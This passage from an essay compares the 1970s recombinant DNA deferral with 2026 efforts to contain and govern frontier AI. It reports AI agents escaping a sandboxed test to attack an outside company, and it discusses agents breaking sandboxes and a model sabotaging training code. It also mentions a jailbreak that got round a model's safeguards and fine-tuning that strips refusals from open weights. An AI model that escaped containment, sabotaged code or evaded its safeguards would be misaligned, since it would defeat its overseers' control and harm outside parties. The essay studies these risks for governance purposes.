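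The 1974 deferral began with the letter, and its signatories asked scientists everywhere to join immediately. In 2026, only the promise of embedded evaluators took effect with the September essay. Anthropic announced the first limits on its own development eleven weeks later, and limits on the other companies still require an agreement or an act of Congress.

The biologists' deferral also had a condition for ending and a meeting to take stock. A waiting period for every new frontier model has no such condition, though Amodei's description of the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" implies that it is temporary. OpenAI's interruption of its training is the closest match to 1974. The company stopped a particular activity because of a particular hazard, added barriers, and resumed work. But its managers alone decided when the barriers were good enough, and they misjudged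 this the first time, in August.

Berg and his colleagues secured a pause that, by their account, everyone kept, while in 2026 two companies reported slowing parts of their work. The biologists could offer only their word, but outside evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days and report it if it does not.

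## Laboratory hazards and the hazards of deployed AI

OpenAI responded to its escapes by adding barriers and resuming work, which makes sense only if barriers can contain the hazard. The first premise of the argument from Asilomar is that they can. The biologists feared a microbe, whereas AI companies and their critics fear several different things, some of which begin only when a product is on sale. Following a single experiment through the biologists' rules makes it easier to judge which of these hazards a barrier could contain.

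### Copying chicken DNA in bacteria

A biologist in 1977 who wanted to study chicken genes by copying them in *E. coli* would probably have started with a "shotgun" experiment. She would have cut all the bird's DNA into fragments, joined the fragments to plasmids and put the plasmids into bacteria. She would not yet have known which genes any of the bacteria carried.

Biologists first had to estimate the hazard. According to Fredrickson, the 1975 working group on DNA from higher organisms had named three dangers. A foreign gene might make the bacterium produce a poison. It might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places. Or the DNA might enter the cells of a plant or animal and change them. Nobody had measured any of these dangers, so the biologists judged the hazard roughly by how closely the animal supplying the DNA resembled people, and so how likely it was to share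 viruses with them. The NIH rules of 1976 were therefore stricter for bird DNA than for frog DNA, and strictest for primate DNA.

The estimate determined the physical containment level. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels, from P1 (ordinary good practice with microbes) to P4 (an isolated laboratory designed for maximum containment). Chicken DNA required P3, which resembled the moderate level of 1975.

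Biologists also needed a weakened host. At the 1975 conference, Roy Curtiss volunteered to engineer a strain of *E. coli* that would quickly die if it escaped, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. By January 1977 the NIH had certified his strain, χ1776, for use with two plasmids. It needed special nutrients to grow and was highly sensitive to bile salts, which are present in the human gut. For certification, its developers had to submit laboratory data showing that the foreign genes would almost never survive outside specially designed conditions.

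The rules always called for both physical and biological containment because each guarded against the failure of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flask in 1,000 spilled and that one spill in a million left surviving bacteria. If the two failures were independent, one flask in a billion would cause a lasting escape.

As the biologist learned more, she could relax her precautions. If she purified a single chicken gene to 99 per cent and had evidence it was harmless, she could go down one step, either to P2 or to a less weakened host. Once she had thoroughly characterised a copied fragment and found no harmful genes in it, she could use P2 and the ordinary laboratory strain.

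Scaling up required a separate review. The NIH kept the ten-litre limit of 1975, but its committee could make exceptions for work of direct benefit to society. The best-documented case is human insulin. Its gene was synthetic, so there was no hidden animal virus to worry about. The California company Genentech had inserted the gene into *E. coli* under contract to the drug company Eli Lilly, which applied for an exception in June 1979. Irving Johnson, Lilly's head of research, wrote in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that the NIH allowed 150-litre containers that October and 2,000-litre ones in 1980, after committee members and officials had visited the plant. By 1983 Lilly was routinely using 10,000-gallon tanks (about 38,000 litres).

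Junod (2007), a historian at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writes that Lilly's bacteria needed such specific nutrients that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The company also made the two chains of the insulin molecule in separate batches, so even a bacterium that escaped and settled in someone's gut could not have made the complete hormone.

Johnson thought the ten-litre limit unreasonable. He traced it to the volume that laboratory centrifuges could conveniently handle, and wrote that nobody had suggested a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous. He had a commercial interest in larger volumes, but the point is fair. The limit was still useful because it meant Lilly had to show outsiders its equipment before production began.

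### What the biologists could count on

The rules dealt with accidents such as spills, aerosols and careless pipetting. They would not have stopped a scientist from deliberately taking a culture out of the laboratory.

The hazard also arose in a known laboratory. The scientist in charge had to estimate the danger when applying for a grant, train the staff, plan for accidents and report any serious illness. The institution had to set up a committee that could inspect and certify the equipment. Laboratory workers would probably have been the first to fall ill, so some laboratories had to test their blood. People taking antibiotics were advised to stay away because the bacteria might establish themselves more easily in their intestines.

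Safety was hard to test in advance. Berg and colleagues admitted in 1975 that little was known about how laboratory strains survived in the outside world, and that molecular biologists did not generally do the experiments needed to find out. Fredrickson notes that the answers would have to come from the very experiments that looked too dangerous to do. The biologists started with weakened hosts and strict precautions, then relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. This approach left room for some mistakes, because laboratories still had their physical barriers when the weakened bacteria proved hardier than expected.

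### Five places where AI hazards arise

Amodei lists the main risks of AI as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Sorting the hazards by where they arise is more useful here, because most of them can begin in more than one place and a barrier protects a particular place. Two of these places involve a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

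| Where the hazard arises | Containment measure | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Sandboxes, no internet access | The system acts on outside computers, though the developer can still shut it down where it runs |
| Internal deployment | Limited permissions, monitoring, a wait before a new model helps to build the next | Mistakes or sabotage enter the company's own code and later models |
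| External deployment | Access only through the company's servers, classifiers that block misuse | Users or third parties come to harm, but the company can change or withdraw the model |
| Theft of weights | Computer security around the files | The thief runs the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get it back |
| Publication of weights | None afterwards; the developer can test or weaken the model beforehand | Anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model, indefinitely |

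Hazards in training and testing can closely resemble a laboratory escape. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents got out of a security test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, it began in an environment the company controlled, and the obvious remedy was a better barrier.

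AI developers, like biologists working with recombinant DNA, have two kinds of barrier. A sandbox corresponds to physical containment, and training a model to behave well corresponds roughly to biological containment, because both build safety into the thing being contained. In a biology laboratory the two barriers fail separately, since a hardier strain does not make a technician more likely to drop the flask. But an AI agent that has not learned to behave well may, unlike a bacterium, try to break out of its sandbox, so a failure of training also makes the sandbox more likely to fail. If training fails in one model out of 1,000 and that model can break any sandbox, the chance of an escape is one in 1,000, however well the sandbox stops accidental leaks.

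AI models also change much faster than the organisms biologists had to contain. The K-12 strain of *E. coli* came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s, and biologists had worked with it for decades by the time of Asilomar. AI developers have to contain each new model when they know least about it. A barrier's success with one generation of models is therefore weak evidence that it will contain the next, and OpenAI's strengthened sandbox did not hold for long.

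Internal deployment is harder to contain because a company cannot seal off a model that its staff use to write code and run experiments on its real systems. Anthropic's 14-day wait works as a quarantine, so it is effective only against faults that show up in those 14 days. If a model put a subtle flaw into the code that trains later models, the company might not notice for months, and withdrawing the model would not remove the flaw.

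External deployment has more in common with Lilly's insulin business than with its laboratory. Lilly kept the bacteria in its tanks and sold the purified hormone, much as a company that offers a chatbot through its own servers keeps the weights and sells the answers. But Lilly was selling a single molecule. It used 12 tests to establish that the product was human insulin, including one that could detect a difference of a single amino acid, and then tried it on volunteers and diabetic patients. No comparable set of tests can cover every answer a chatbot might give to millions of people. On the other hand, an AI company can change its model for all its customers at once if something goes wrong.

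The 1975 rules did not address theft. At that time a thief needed a physical sample, and laboratories could lock samples away. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay by the biotechnology company Asimov, explains that customers can now order DNA by sending a supplier a file with its sequence, so locking up samples gives less protection. Many suppliers screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. AI weights have always been files. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the company may never notice. After that, the only remaining control is over the hardware needed to run the model, just as DNA suppliers now control the synthesis of the molecule.

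### Harm without an escape

Barriers are of little use when the harm comes from people using a product as its maker intended. The economic disruption on Amodei's list would occur because AI systems did their work well and cheaply enough for employers to prefer them, not because anything had escaped. Critics of the 2023 letter had made a similar point about the harms of existing systems.

Even when the harm is a malfunction, scale affects engineered bacteria and chatbots differently. A larger tank of insulin bacteria contains more of the same organism, so a small batch is a fair guide to a big one, whereas a chatbot with more users gets more kinds of request, including some that no tester thought of. Suppose that one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong. A company that tested 100,000 conversations would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. With 100 million conversations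 a day, it should expect about ten. Gradual release helps because the company can find some of these failures while there are fewer users to harm.

The Asimov essay proposes judging the misuse risk of a new technology by asking whether it would overcome protections that currently keep people safe. In 2015 researchers at Stanford engineered yeast to make opioids, but the yields were so low that a single dose would have taken thousands of litres. The researchers did not consider the yeast a major risk at the time because the difficulty of scaling up was still a protection. The question was harder to settle for language models. Studies by groups from RAND, MIT and OpenAI came to very different conclusions about whether the models created new biological risks. The essay attributes this mainly to disagreement about existing protections, in particular how much safety depends on dangerous information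 being hard to find.

Models have become far more capable since those studies, so the particular findings may be out of date, but the same difficulty remains. A laboratory can measure whether a weakened strain survives in conditions like those outside, but the danger of a helpful answer depends on what the person asking already knows and can do, so a developer could examine its model thoroughly and still misjudge the danger.

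Developers also cannot withdraw a model once they publish its weights, because users keep copies on their own computers. Users can train the model further, which may stop it from refusing harmful requests. A developer can weaken the model before publication, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and this is the nearest thing in AI to Curtiss's strain. However, people can deliberately restore a weakened model's abilities by training it on the missing material, whereas a weakened bacterium can recover only by chance, through a mutation or by picking up new genes.

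### Organisms meant for release

Biologists also came to face hazards from organisms they intended to release. In 1975 Berg and colleagues warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used recombinant DNA on a large scale, and they wanted data on survival and infectivity before anyone tried. Their list of barred experiments did not include deliberate release, but in 1976 the NIH forbade laboratories to release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. Singer explains that some of the most useful organisms might one day have to be released, if only to find out whether they worked.

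The NIH's environmental statement warned that if a dangerous organism found a suitable place to live and multiplied, "[s]ubsequent cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent." The same could be said of a model's published weights. Judge J. Skelly Wright quoted the NIH's sentence in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals ruling on the first planned releases of genetically engineered organisms.

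The absolute ban had lasted only until December 1978, when the NIH let its director make exceptions for experiments that presented no significant risk to health or the environment. He suggested that more definite standards might follow, but none did. Between 1981 and 1983 the director approved three field tests. The first was of corn modified by Ronald Davis, a signatory of the 1974 letter, and the second was of tomato and tobacco plants at Cornell. Neither test took place, for practical reasons.

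The third was for bacteria from which scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had deleted the genetic information that helps ice to form. They hoped the bacteria would protect potatoes, tomatoes and beans from frost. Environmental groups sued, and a judge stopped the experiment a week before it was due to begin in May 1984. The appeals court kept the experiment on hold until the NIH had properly assessed its environmental effects, but lifted the lower court's ban on approving other releases.

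Oversight then moved away from the NIH. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility among agencies that already regulated food, drugs, pesticides and agriculture, and the first approved field test of altered bacteria followed in 1987. According to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, regulators had permitted more than 50 releases by 1989. They judged each release by what the new gene did and where it came from, how well the organism might compete in the wild, whether it could pass the gene on, and how large the test site was. They allowed these releases because the organisms seemed to pose little risk and the tests were small, and they often required measures to contain the organisms.

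Defenders of the Asilomar analogy can use this history to answer the objection about intended use. Where a barrier would have defeated the purpose, biologists waited, and then ran trials on one small plot at a time. An AI company can similarly give a new model to a few vetted customers before everyone else. Anthropic's delay of general releases is a step of this kind.

This is a good answer for models that stay on a company's servers, but it supports a different conclusion from the one people usually draw from Asilomar. When the NIH barred releases in 1976, its director noted that they were not yet feasible, so scientists were giving up something they could not yet do. Once they could, the arrangements that grew out of the 1975 conference proved inadequate. In 1984 a congressional subcommittee found that the NIH's committee lacked both the expertise and the jurisdiction to evaluate the environmental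 hazards. The subcommittee described the danger as low in probability but high in consequence, and wanted approvals to stop until an interagency panel could review each release. Lawsuits and government agencies filled the gap. According to Fredrickson, European officials later drafted separate directives for the "contained use" and "deliberate release" of modified organisms. This suggests that they too saw these as different problems.

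A field trial of a microbe lets a regulator learn from a small release before allowing a larger one. This isn't possible with published model weights, because a developer who puts them online makes the whole release at once. Any test of what the model can do therefore has to come before publication. In some respects a published model is still less alarming than a microbe, because it needs people to copy it and expensive hardware to run it, and users will lose interest as better models appear.

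The 1975 rules are therefore a good guide to the hazards of training and testing AI, provided that developers expect a capable system to work against its barriers. They are a partial guide to internal deployment and the theft of weights, where the company knows what it has to protect but may face deliberate attempts to evade its precautions. The field trial, with staged access and a regulator who can refuse permission, is a better precedent for models that the public uses through a company's servers. Containment can no longer help once a developer has published the weights.

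## Whether a few firms with large computers make a small community

A barrier protects people only if everyone doing the dangerous work puts one up. The argument from Asilomar therefore also depends on the people doing the work being few and within reach of an appeal. Both conditions held for molecular biology in 1974. They may seem to hold for frontier AI too, because only a handful of companies can afford the computers it requires.

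### What made the biologists a community

Probably dozens of laboratories could carry out the deferred experiments in 1974. The 1975 conference drew only about 150 people, so there can hardly have been many more. The leading scientists went to the same meetings and asked one another for plasmids, and Berg could win Cohen's support simply by inviting him to sign.

Molecular biologists also had little to gain from cheating. They earned credit for experiments by publishing them, so anyone who had cloned tumour-virus DNA in the autumn of 1974 would have had to reveal the breach to benefit. A cheat could have withheld the result until the deferral ended, but colleagues would then have asked when the work was done. Most of these scientists also relied on public grants. The NIH had no rules on recombinant DNA until after the conference, but its grantees knew they depended on its money, and the French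 research agency enforced the deferral through its grant reviews.

The biologists therefore had three advantages. Their field was small enough for one letter to reach its members. They trusted one another enough to believe that holding back would not hand the discovery to a rival. And there was leverage over people who disagreed, such as Anderson, who thought the appeal pompous but complied anyway. These advantages are easy to confuse because the biologists had all three, but a group can have one without the others. The nuclear arms race of the 1950s had very few participants and almost no trust. Millions of drivers who have never met mostly keep to the speed limit because the police can take away their licences.

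### How compute keeps the number small

Stuart Russell suggested in 2014 that advanced AI would be easier to police than gene splicing because it needs so much infrastructure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues developed this idea in detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its 19 authors include several OpenAI employees and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped with the 2023 letter.

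"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that four properties make compute a good point at which to control AI. It is detectable, because training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure computing power and check companies' reports. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, manufacture, and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the circuits. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties to the same degree, because people can copy them at almost no cost. The biologists had no equivalent of the chip, since anyone given a single sample of a plasmid could grow more.

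Sastry and colleagues describe ways to use these properties. Cloud companies could report large training runs, governments could keep an international register of chips, and hardware could limit how many chips work together or require several parties to approve a risky run. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable, and some still need fundamental research.

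Ownership has become more concentrated since they wrote. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data do not cover every owner, and Epoch converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

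The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company's |
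| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its parent company's |

Five developers are far fewer than the laboratories of 1974, and one person could quickly contact all their chief executives. It is harder to get commitments from them, though, because the head of an AI company answers to a board and investors, whereas Berg could give up an experiment on his own authority.

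The list also leaves out others who could join it. According to an Epoch AI analysis, the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, although their share may grow a good deal within a few years. Some of the rest serves cloud customers and other AI products, and its owners could redirect it. A newcomer would also need less compute than the table suggests. Epoch estimates that a laboratory with a million H100 equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so one such run needs only some tens of thousands of chips. When the 2023 letter set its threshold at GPT-4, very few companies could cross it, but the same threshold would apply to a much larger group today.

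### How fast the circle widens

Over time, more companies can build a given model because training it keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a model with a particular capability costs $1 billion to train today, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for that capability threefold each year. After *t* years the cost is $1 billion ÷ 3^*t*, which reaches $10 million when *t* is ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. Cheaper chips would shorten that time.

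Threefold a year is a reasonable starting figure. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. That is 2.8-fold a year, which would lengthen the 4.2 years to 4.4. But their data ended in 2023, before AI did much of the research. If AI's help has doubled the pace of efficiency gains, as METR found it has nearly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, each year now brings two years' worth of savings, and the compute needed falls about ninefold a year. That is an extrapolation from one company, so the table shows both rates.

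| Fall in compute needed | Time until the $1 billion run costs $10 million | Its cost after 7 months | Its cost after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 4.2 years | $527 million | $111 million |
| Ninefold a year | 2.1 years | $278 million | $12 million |

The biologists' deferral lasted seven months. A pause of that length would not let many new companies in at either rate, since few could spend $278 million on one training run. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and after two years at the faster rate a well-funded start-up or a university consortium could pay for the run. A slowdown might lower the rate, because the leading companies find many of the efficiencies, or raise it, if companies barred from training larger models had their researchers work on getting more out of small ones.

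How much this matters depends on the danger. Some dangers, most clearly runaway self-improvement, come from whichever model is most capable at the time. The leaders' budgets keep growing, so the companies able to train the most capable model may remain few even as older capabilities become cheap. Other dangers arise at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if better models exist, and the number of people able to train one only goes up. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the weaknesses of their approach, along with specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute.

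Legal thresholds weaken for the same reason. A Tech Policy Press article on the American government's rules for frontier models calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can arrange its training to stay under a threshold, or add capabilities later with further training that uses little compute. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have lowered its threshold as algorithms improved. But a lower threshold applies to more companies, so a rule that at first covers a few large firms gradually comes to cover the whole industry.

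Published weights spread capabilities without any training at all. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later it led the open-weight models in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

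This lag limits how long the leaders can act alone. If the followers are six months behind and keep going at the same speed, they will draw level with a leader that stops for six months, and from then on the pause depends on them too. In practice the followers might take longer to catch up, since they have less compute and it is easier to copy what somebody else has shown to be possible than to go past it. The leaders can't count on secrecy to lengthen the lag. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, according to Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb, which is summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025). Ord concluded that AI companies could not leave safety work until just before they reached powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind even if the companies' security were as good as the Manhattan Project's.

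A pause of a few months at the frontier would involve fewer actors than recombinant DNA research had, so the premise of a small community holds in terms of number. It fails for a slowdown of two years or more unless the Chinese developers take part, and for any attempt to keep a fixed level of capability from becoming widely available.

### Rivals who know one another

The leaders of American AI know one another about as well as the biologists did, but this matters less because their companies don't have to publish. A biologist who broke an agreement would ordinarily have revealed it by publishing the work. An AI company can profit from a better training method for years without describing it, so a breach might never come to light through normal business.

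Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to replace trust with outside inspection. That could work as well as trust, or better, but only at companies that let the evaluators in. Having few competitors doesn't help much here. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, investment in safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

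The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how far public agreement extended by November 2026. President Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November, and about 50 people joined by video. Under the text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers who signed agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies also promised to share information about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the signatories did not agree on any level of risk at which companies would have to use the shutdown mechanisms.

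The official lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says others could still sign. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral appear on both.

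The United States and China did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either, and neither list includes SpaceXAI or any Chinese company. Of the five developers in Epoch's table, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and together they used a little under half of the five's compute. Microsoft was the only one of the five largest owners of compute to sign. The two scientists furthest ahead with the recombinant DNA technique signed the 1974 letter, and the others who mattered went along with it. Without Google, Meta and China, the declaration covers roughly half the field, and its signatories would still have to worry about the other half.

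The American and Chinese governments have dealt with each other separately. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

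An incident channel is useful, and it is the part of this that most resembles Pollack's telephone call to Berg. But Berg acted on the call because he respected Pollack, and calls between Washington and Beijing will have to work without that respect. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, included in Hatz's review, found that countries could share complicated safety technology only with close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Verifying a limit on self-improving AI would also expose a good deal of secret information.

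Another lesson in Hatz's review counts against the way American executives present their plan. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy because, as Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues read the history, it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei has told Americans that a coordinated slowdown need not reduce their country's lead, which may persuade Washington but gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

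Moonshot, a Chinese company, left material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in October. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33. Even so, Moonshot held back for the sake of safety without having signed an agreement, much as many biologists outside Berg's circle had done in 1974.

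Mutual trust is the weakest of the three advantages in AI. Inspections could replace it among the American companies that agree to them, but the United States and China have no such arrangement yet.

### Leverage over those who refuse

Grants gave the NIH influence because biologists needed them continually and could not easily get the money elsewhere. The American government showed in June 2026 that it can also stop a company quickly. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company could not comply while keeping the models available to anyone, so it withdrew both for all customers that night, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*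 (2026).

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep Fable's users from reaching the powerful hacking abilities of Mythos, its underlying model. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought it minor, since other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and customers regained access the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American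 interests.

The order was stronger than anything the NIH could do to a private company in the 1970s, but it was a poor substitute for grant conditions. The NIH published its guidelines, so a laboratory could read the rules before starting work, whereas Anthropic learned the rule only when it broke it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and objected that export-control law was never meant for this purpose. The order also did not pause development. It cut off customers' access and took tools away from some of Anthropic's staff, but it did not prevent the company from training its next model.

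The government's motive was also in doubt. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. People who dislike a rule may still obey it if they think the enforcer is honest. Biologists had little reason to think the NIH was using containment rules to settle a quarrel with one laboratory.

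The government has some case here. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, and critics in Kahn's article thought the company had invited the order. Anthropic also agrees that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. So the dispute is more about procedure than about whether such a power should exist.

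Procedure has improved only a little since then. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, after what Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes as pressure from the administration. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered. A company can't hold back to satisfy a rule it is not allowed to see, though uncertainty may make it more careful.

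The framework also does not reach beyond the United States. It excludes open models and depends on developers' cooperation, which Chinese companies have little reason to offer. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a consultant who said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Moonshot's and Alibaba's models. The obvious way to influence Chinese developers is through the supply of advanced chips, but Ball noted that the administration favoured exporting them to China, which would give up much of that influence.

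Compute is the closest thing in AI to an NIH grant. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on a few big cloud companies for it, according to Epoch AI. Those companies could write safety conditions into their leases, just as the NIH attached conditions to its money, but they have less reason to. The NIH did not compete with its grantees, whereas Google rents chips to Anthropic and builds rival models, so refusing to rent to Anthropic would look like an attempt to hurt a competitor. A cloud company that insisted on strict conditions might also lose the customer to another. Cloud companies have much less power over Google and Meta, which own enormous numbers of chips, although Epoch AI reports that Google rents some capacity from SpaceX. A law that put the same conditions on every large data centre would solve these problems within one country.

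The US government therefore has more leverage over American companies than the biologists' funders ever had over them, but it has so far used that leverage without published rules. The companies' peers have almost none. Washington's only leverage over Chinese companies is its ability to block chip sales, and the rest belongs to Beijing.

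## Commercial stakes and the cost of holding back

The third premise of the argument from Asilomar is that researchers lose little by holding back. If that were true of AI developers, governments would need less leverage over them. It was nearly true of the biologists of 1974, who drew academic salaries, mostly relied on public grants, and could carry on with most of their work under the letter. But Berg's laboratory had already lost out by holding back earlier, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the deferral.

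### What caution cost Berg's laboratory

By June 1972 Janet Mertz, the student whose plan had alarmed Pollack, had nearly everything she needed to be the first person to copy a foreign gene in bacteria. She and Ronald Davis had discovered that one restriction enzyme leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA, and she had used those ends to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, she replied that she had sterilised it instead.

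According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the halt to Berg's tumour-virus work inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer an opportunity to move ahead. Cohen worked down the hall from Berg. He and Boyer applied Mertz and Davis's method to bacterial plasmids and succeeded in March 1973. That autumn John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg learned of this work only afterwards and was upset because his group had lost its lead.

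The 1974 letter avoided this problem by calling on everyone to stop together. A biologist who deferred an experiment that summer could expect rivals to defer it too, so each gave up much less by waiting than Berg had when he held back earlier.

Delay could also harm patients. At the January 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the effort to control cancer. He suggested that even five or ten deaths among researchers might be acceptable given the lives the research would save. Amodei has a similar reason for wanting AI soon, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Black's objection was weak against a seven-month deferral of two types of experiment, but it is stronger against slowing a whole technology for a year or two, if AI will do as much for medicine as Amodei expects.

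### A patent filed during the deferral

Biologists saw early that the technique might make money. Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed in 1969 that cells carrying foreign genes could mass-produce human hormones. On 20 May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached Berg and Cohen. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated, then accepted Reimers's argument that the university should not leave all the profits to private industry.

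| Date | Safety | Business |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Berg's committee is preparing its letter | Cohen reports the invention to Stanford's licensing office |
| July 1974 | Cohen and Boyer sign the letter | |
| November 1974 | The deferral is in force | Stanford applies for the patent |
| February 1975 | The conference replaces the deferral with graded rules | Stanford officials discuss dropping the application |
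| March 1975 | The NIH has adopted the interim rules | The patent office accepts most of the claims on the process |
| April 1976 | The NIH is preparing its guidelines | Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson found Genentech |

Stanford's lawyer asked co-authors on the relevant papers to give up any claim to be inventors, but Morrow and Robert Helling refused. Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. Two weeks before the conference, Reimers described a discussion at Stanford about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". The university's lawyer offered reassurance that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally.

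Few participants in the 1975 conference knew about the patent application. Helling asked Cohen about it there, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Michael Rogers, covering the meeting for *Rolling Stone*, described a man hiding behind his hat like a newly arrested mobster, and Cohen later admitted it was him. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) reports that representatives of several companies also attended. Yi notes that Cobb had earlier argued that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. The conference is therefore poor evidence that scientists can agree on restraint when they know that some of them may profit.

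Commercial interests were present in 1974, but the deferral hardly affected them. Stanford's patent application claimed a method that Cohen and Boyer had already published, so filing it did not require anyone to perform a deferred experiment. No company yet had a product that the deferral could delay.

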